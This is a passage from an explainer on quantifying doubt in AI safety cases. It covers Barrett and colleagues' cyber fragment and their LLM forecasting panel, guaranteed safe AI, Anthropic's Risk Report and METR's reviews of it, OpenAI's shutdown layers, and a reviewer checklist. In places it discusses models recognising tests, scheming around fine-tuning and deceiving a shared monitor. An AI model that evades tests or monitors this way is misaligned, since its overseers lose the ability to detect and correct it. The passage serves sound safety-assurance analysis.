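The doubt in the whole equals the sum of the separate doubts only if the failures are mutually exclusive, meaning that no two can happen together. Barrett and colleagues instead give the condition as independence when they derive the sum. Suppose detection fails with probability 0.4 and shutdown with probability 0.2. If the two failures are independent, both happen with probability 0.08, so the chance of at least one is 0.52 rather than 0.6. In the paper's own results, multiplying the separate confidences, which is correct under independence, gives an overall confidence of 0.2, while summing the doubts gives 0.

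They also list independence among the assumptions behind the sum of doubts, but the bound doesn't require it. The three subclaims probably aren't independent because, as Barrett and colleagues point out, the monitoring, the update and the shutdown may all depend on the same budget and team. A reader who believed the bound required independence might discard it when it is most useful.

Bloomfield and Rushby later argued that the product is exact for this fragment because each activity starts from the success of the one before, so the three confidences are the terms of the chain rule. This is right only if the assessor estimated each confidence on the assumption that the earlier activities had succeeded. The 0.81 would have to be the confidence in a timely update given that detection took no more than a day, which may be higher than the confidence after a late detection. The 0.48 for detection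 is also a product of two numbers, and multiplying those assumes that the evidence is equally convincing whether or not the sideclaim is true.

The safety case would need to address two defeaters before anyone could rely much on these numbers. The first is that attackers try to avoid detection, and some have exploited software flaws for long periods before anyone else noticed the flaws. The second is that managers may hesitate to follow the emergency procedure, because shutting down a commercial AI system is expensive. A successful drill is weak evidence of what they would do with real money at stake.

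### Language models as a panel of experts

Some of the confidence levels in such a case are forecasts, such as whether executives would shut a system down. To estimate them, Barrett and colleagues automated the Delphi method, which asks experts for their estimates over several rounds. Their experts were 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, each assigned one of 40 roles such as economist or policy analyst. The process stopped when the standard deviation of the answers fell below 10 percentage points, or after five rounds. The final estimate gave more weight to copies whose answers changed little between rounds.

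Barrett and colleagues tested the panel on 100 yes-or-no questions with known outcomes from the forecasting website Metaculus, all posted after the model's training data ended. The panel gave less extreme probabilities than the human forecasters, and they report that it was better calibrated on this set. The copies also tended to disagree more when the panel was wrong, though this result fell just short of conventional statistical significance ($p = 0.053$).

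This is modest evidence. Good calibration doesn't show that a forecaster can tell likely events from unlikely ones. If half the events in a set happen, a panel that answers 50% every time is perfectly calibrated, but its answers don't indicate which events will happen. A hundred questions are also too few to test the 99.3% that the cyber case needs.

The panel then estimated the probability that each of eight defeaters in the cyber case was justified. Seven estimates fell between 62% and 73%. The other was 19%, for the possibility that models scheme and get around fine-tuning. Across ten repetitions, the standard deviation was between 4 and 7 percentage points. Barrett and colleagues value this consistency, but copies of one model share its errors, so they can agree and all be wrong. The weighting also favours copies whose estimates don't change, whether or not those estimates are right.

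Several of the defeaters are also too vague to be true or false. One is "cyber risks may outpace monitoring", which no observation could refute because it is only about what *may* happen. An estimate of 71% would mean more if the statement were "in the next year, at least one novel attack that uses this system goes undetected for more than a day". A team that wants to use stronger current models as assessors should first rewrite the statements this way, then score the models on questions about similar systems.

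### Guaranteed safe AI

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues propose three components for giving advanced AI systems the kind of guarantee that the car has.

- A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings.
- A safety specification states mathematically which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

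In the car's case, the world model is the equations of motion with their disturbance bound, the specification is the margin to the corridor's edge, and the verifier is the reachability computation. The result is again a conditional guarantee, though it may be a probability, such as "the chance of catastrophe is at most one in a million if the world model is right". That figure leaves out the chance that the world model is wrong, which may account for most of the risk, as in the collider example.

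Two later projects developed the idea. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency funds Safeguarded AI, a programme that aims to have capable AI systems help build world models and proofs for specific uses, such as running an electricity grid. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues replace the single world model with many competing hypotheses. Before the AI acts, a guardrail searches for plausible and pessimistic hypotheses and uses them to bound the probability of harm.

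Suppose three hypotheses have probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01 given the data so far, and the chance of harm from an action is 0.001, 0.02 and 0.5 under them, respectively. The weighted average chance of harm is about 0.008. A guardrail that uses the highest chance of harm among hypotheses with a probability of at least 0.05 would use 0.02. Lowering that threshold to 0.005 raises the figure to 0.5. The lower threshold protects against the unlikely hypothesis but will also block many harmless actions. The mathematical bound holds only if the true hypothesis is among those considered, so some doubt about the world model remains.

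### When the world model and the specification dominate

An AI agent that writes software, gives advice and negotiates with people lacks the small world and simple specification of a car on a skidpad. Its world model would have to predict how people respond, including people who want to misuse the agent, and nobody has a formula for every effect that counts as harm. *Safe AI* makes a similar point about self-driving vehicles and other machines in open environments. Engineers can't list every condition such a machine will meet, and conditions change after the design is finished. The specification therefore differs from what people intend, particularly when the machine takes over decisions that used to depend on human intuition or ethical judgement.

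Dickson takes the objection further in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), arguing that any proof about the physical world applies only to a simplified model of it. For example, proving that a new DNA sequence is harmless would require a model of everything the sequence might do in a human body. Suppose an assessor's doubts about an open-ended agent are 0.3 for the world model, 0.3 for the specification and 0.001 for the verifier. Perfecting the verifier would reduce the sum of these doubts from 0.601 to 0.6.

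Supporters reply that a world model doesn't have to predict everything, because it can allow for a range of outcomes, as the car's disturbance bound does. If the range is too wide, the system can do very little, just as a large disturbance bound leaves the car no room to drive. Supporters also reply that developers can limit the guarantee to a narrow task. If an AI designs a controller for a power station, engineers can verify the controller without a model of the AI. This answers the objection for that task, provided the AI can affect the world only through the controller.

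The third reply is that ordinary testing has the same problem. Someone who tests an AI agent also needs a view of what counts as harm and of how the test differs from the real world, but can leave both unstated. A formal approach has the advantage of requiring developers to write these views down, so that other people can challenge them, but it doesn't reduce the doubts.

The objection seems right for general-purpose agents but much weaker for narrow systems. AI has also made proofs far easier to produce, as the computer-checked classification of finite simple groups shows. This reduces doubt about the proof, which is the smallest of the three doubts, so a growing share of the remaining doubt will concern the world model and the specification.

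### What developers and reviewers do now

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers three kinds of catastrophic risk. One is misalignment, meaning AI systems that pursue goals their developers did not intend. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes the part on misalignment as more formal than the other two. That part rests on eight main claims, and their structure resembles that of the car's safety case. Claim 7, for example, is that the threat modelling is sufficient, which corresponds to the completeness assumption.

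The headings express likelihood in words. Claim 3, that "unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely", is stronger than the conclusion drawn from any one of its four lines of evidence. Experience with earlier models and an alignment assessment each support "unlikely". Experiments with deliberately harmful training and an analysis of the actual training each support "somewhat unlikely".

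That can be legitimate if the four lines of evidence fail for different reasons. Suppose "unlikely" means 20% and "somewhat unlikely" means 35%. If the four are independent, as diverse subclaims should be, multiplying the doubts gives $0.2 \times 0.35 \times 0.35 \times 0.2$, or about 0.5%. If they all share a blind spot, the doubt could stay near 20%. Anthropic lists one possible blind spot among its limitations: models may recognise tests more often than it believes. A model that does so could behave well in the alignment assessment, and earlier models could have done the same. Readers can't tell from words such as "very unlikely" how much independence the conclusion assumes.

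METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, assessed this argument in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Its best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. It found the report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment. In safety-case terms, METR thought that most of the support for the conclusion came from the branch about limited abilities, which will weaken as models improve.

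The terms of the review also matter. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto or redact their text, though it made no redactions. Anthropic shared extensive non-public data with METR for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026). METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR's earlier *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the February 2026 report did not adequately support its own conclusion. Good reviews judge a conclusion separately from the argument for it, because the conclusion can be true even if the argument is weak.

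OpenAI is at an earlier stage with safety cases. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, calls them "an aspirational north star" and says they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. Its first guidelines cover technical safeguards, operations and the investigation of misalignment incidents. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, describes layers of protection from research to public release, with a review before a model moves to the next stage. One layer is a central system that can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

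In Barrett and colleagues' fragment, if shutdown were certain to work, the combined confidence of the three subclaims would rise from 0.22 to $0.48 \times 0.81$, or 0.39. Most of the remaining doubt would concern detection, and halting within 35 seconds helps only after someone has noticed a problem and given the order. A common cause could also defeat several layers. If every stage uses the same type of monitor, a model that can deceive that monitor gets past all the stages.

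In both cases the overall judgement is in words. METR agrees that the risk is "low" but does not give a probability, and none of the three headings in OpenAI's guidelines concerns estimating or combining doubts. Anthropic does combine its claims, but it grades them in words and combines the grades by judgement.

### Whether to publish a number

Many people who work on safety cases distrust quantitative methods. Barrett and colleagues cite a study by Diemert, Shortt and Weber, who interviewed 19 practitioners about how they gain confidence in a safety case. Thirteen had a negative view of quantitative methods, one had a positive view, and five had no opinion or gave unclear answers. Some doubted that anyone could reduce a detailed assessment to a single value. Bloomfield and Rushby write that the absolute values carry "little significance" and use them mainly to compare arguments or find weak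 parts. Graydon and Holloway's counterexamples are another reason for caution.

Publishing the estimated probability can also create bad incentives. A developer that needs 95% to launch can reach it by leaving out an assumption, merging two doubts into one or asking a more optimistic expert. A reader who sees only the final figure can't detect any of this.

Stating confidence in words has the same weaknesses as stating it in numbers, and makes them harder to see. "Very unlikely" can mean 5% to one reader and 0.1% to another, just as "fair chance" meant different things to different readers before the Bay of Pigs invasion. Words also make it hard to see whether ten small doubts add up to a large one. Even an embarrassing number can be useful. If a developer's own estimates give a lower bound of only 60% on the probability that a catastrophe won't happen, the public has good reason to want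 to know, even if the true figure might be anywhere between 60% and 95%.

The best compromise is to publish each doubt as a range, with the evidence for it, and then the bounds on the total. For the car, the team would report the six doubts, a total doubt between 0.05 and 0.165, and a chance of harm of at most 0.0825. Readers who disagree about the tyres can replace that range and recalculate. For catastrophic risks, the bounds may be too wide to show that a system is safe enough. The developer should then publish them anyway and argue for safety on other grounds, such as the system's limited abilities or a small first deployment, instead of choosing a precise figure that nobody can support.

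### A checklist for reviewers

Developers who write a safety case for their own system want it to succeed, which affects how they look for evidence. Barrett and colleagues therefore recommend explicitly assigning other people to defeat the argument, much as a court has a prosecution and a defence. They cite an outside review of a missile defence system that uncovered a risk of accidental launch. A reviewer with that task can work through these questions.

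1. Does the top claim name the system, the setting, the period and the harms? "The model is safe" names none of them.
2. Which assumptions does the argument use without stating them? Starting conditions, delays, software versions and the users' behaviour are common omissions.
3. What observation would show that each assumption is false? If nobody can name one, ask the developer to rewrite the assumption before estimating it.
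4. What did each piece of evidence measure, and where does the argument use it to support something broader? A test of a model without internet access is weak evidence about the same model with it.
5. Are any defeaters unresolved? If one affects a required claim, postpone the calculation.
6. Is each number a rate in the world or someone's confidence, and does it cover one action, one session or the whole deployment?
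7. Do the doubts in the required claims add up to roughly the developer's total? If the total is much smaller, look for an average or for doubts that the developer multiplied together.
8. Where the argument relies on a backup or on several lines of evidence, what could defeat them all at once? Ask for a test that creates that condition.
9. Does the decision change if the least certain estimates are ten times worse? If so, those estimates need better evidence first.
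10. How likely is serious harm if the argument is wrong, and what evidence supports that figure?
11. Who searched for flaws, what could they see, and could the developer change or block their findings?
12. Which events reopen the case? A new model, a new tool, a new group of users or a monitor that falls below its expected detection rate should each require another review.
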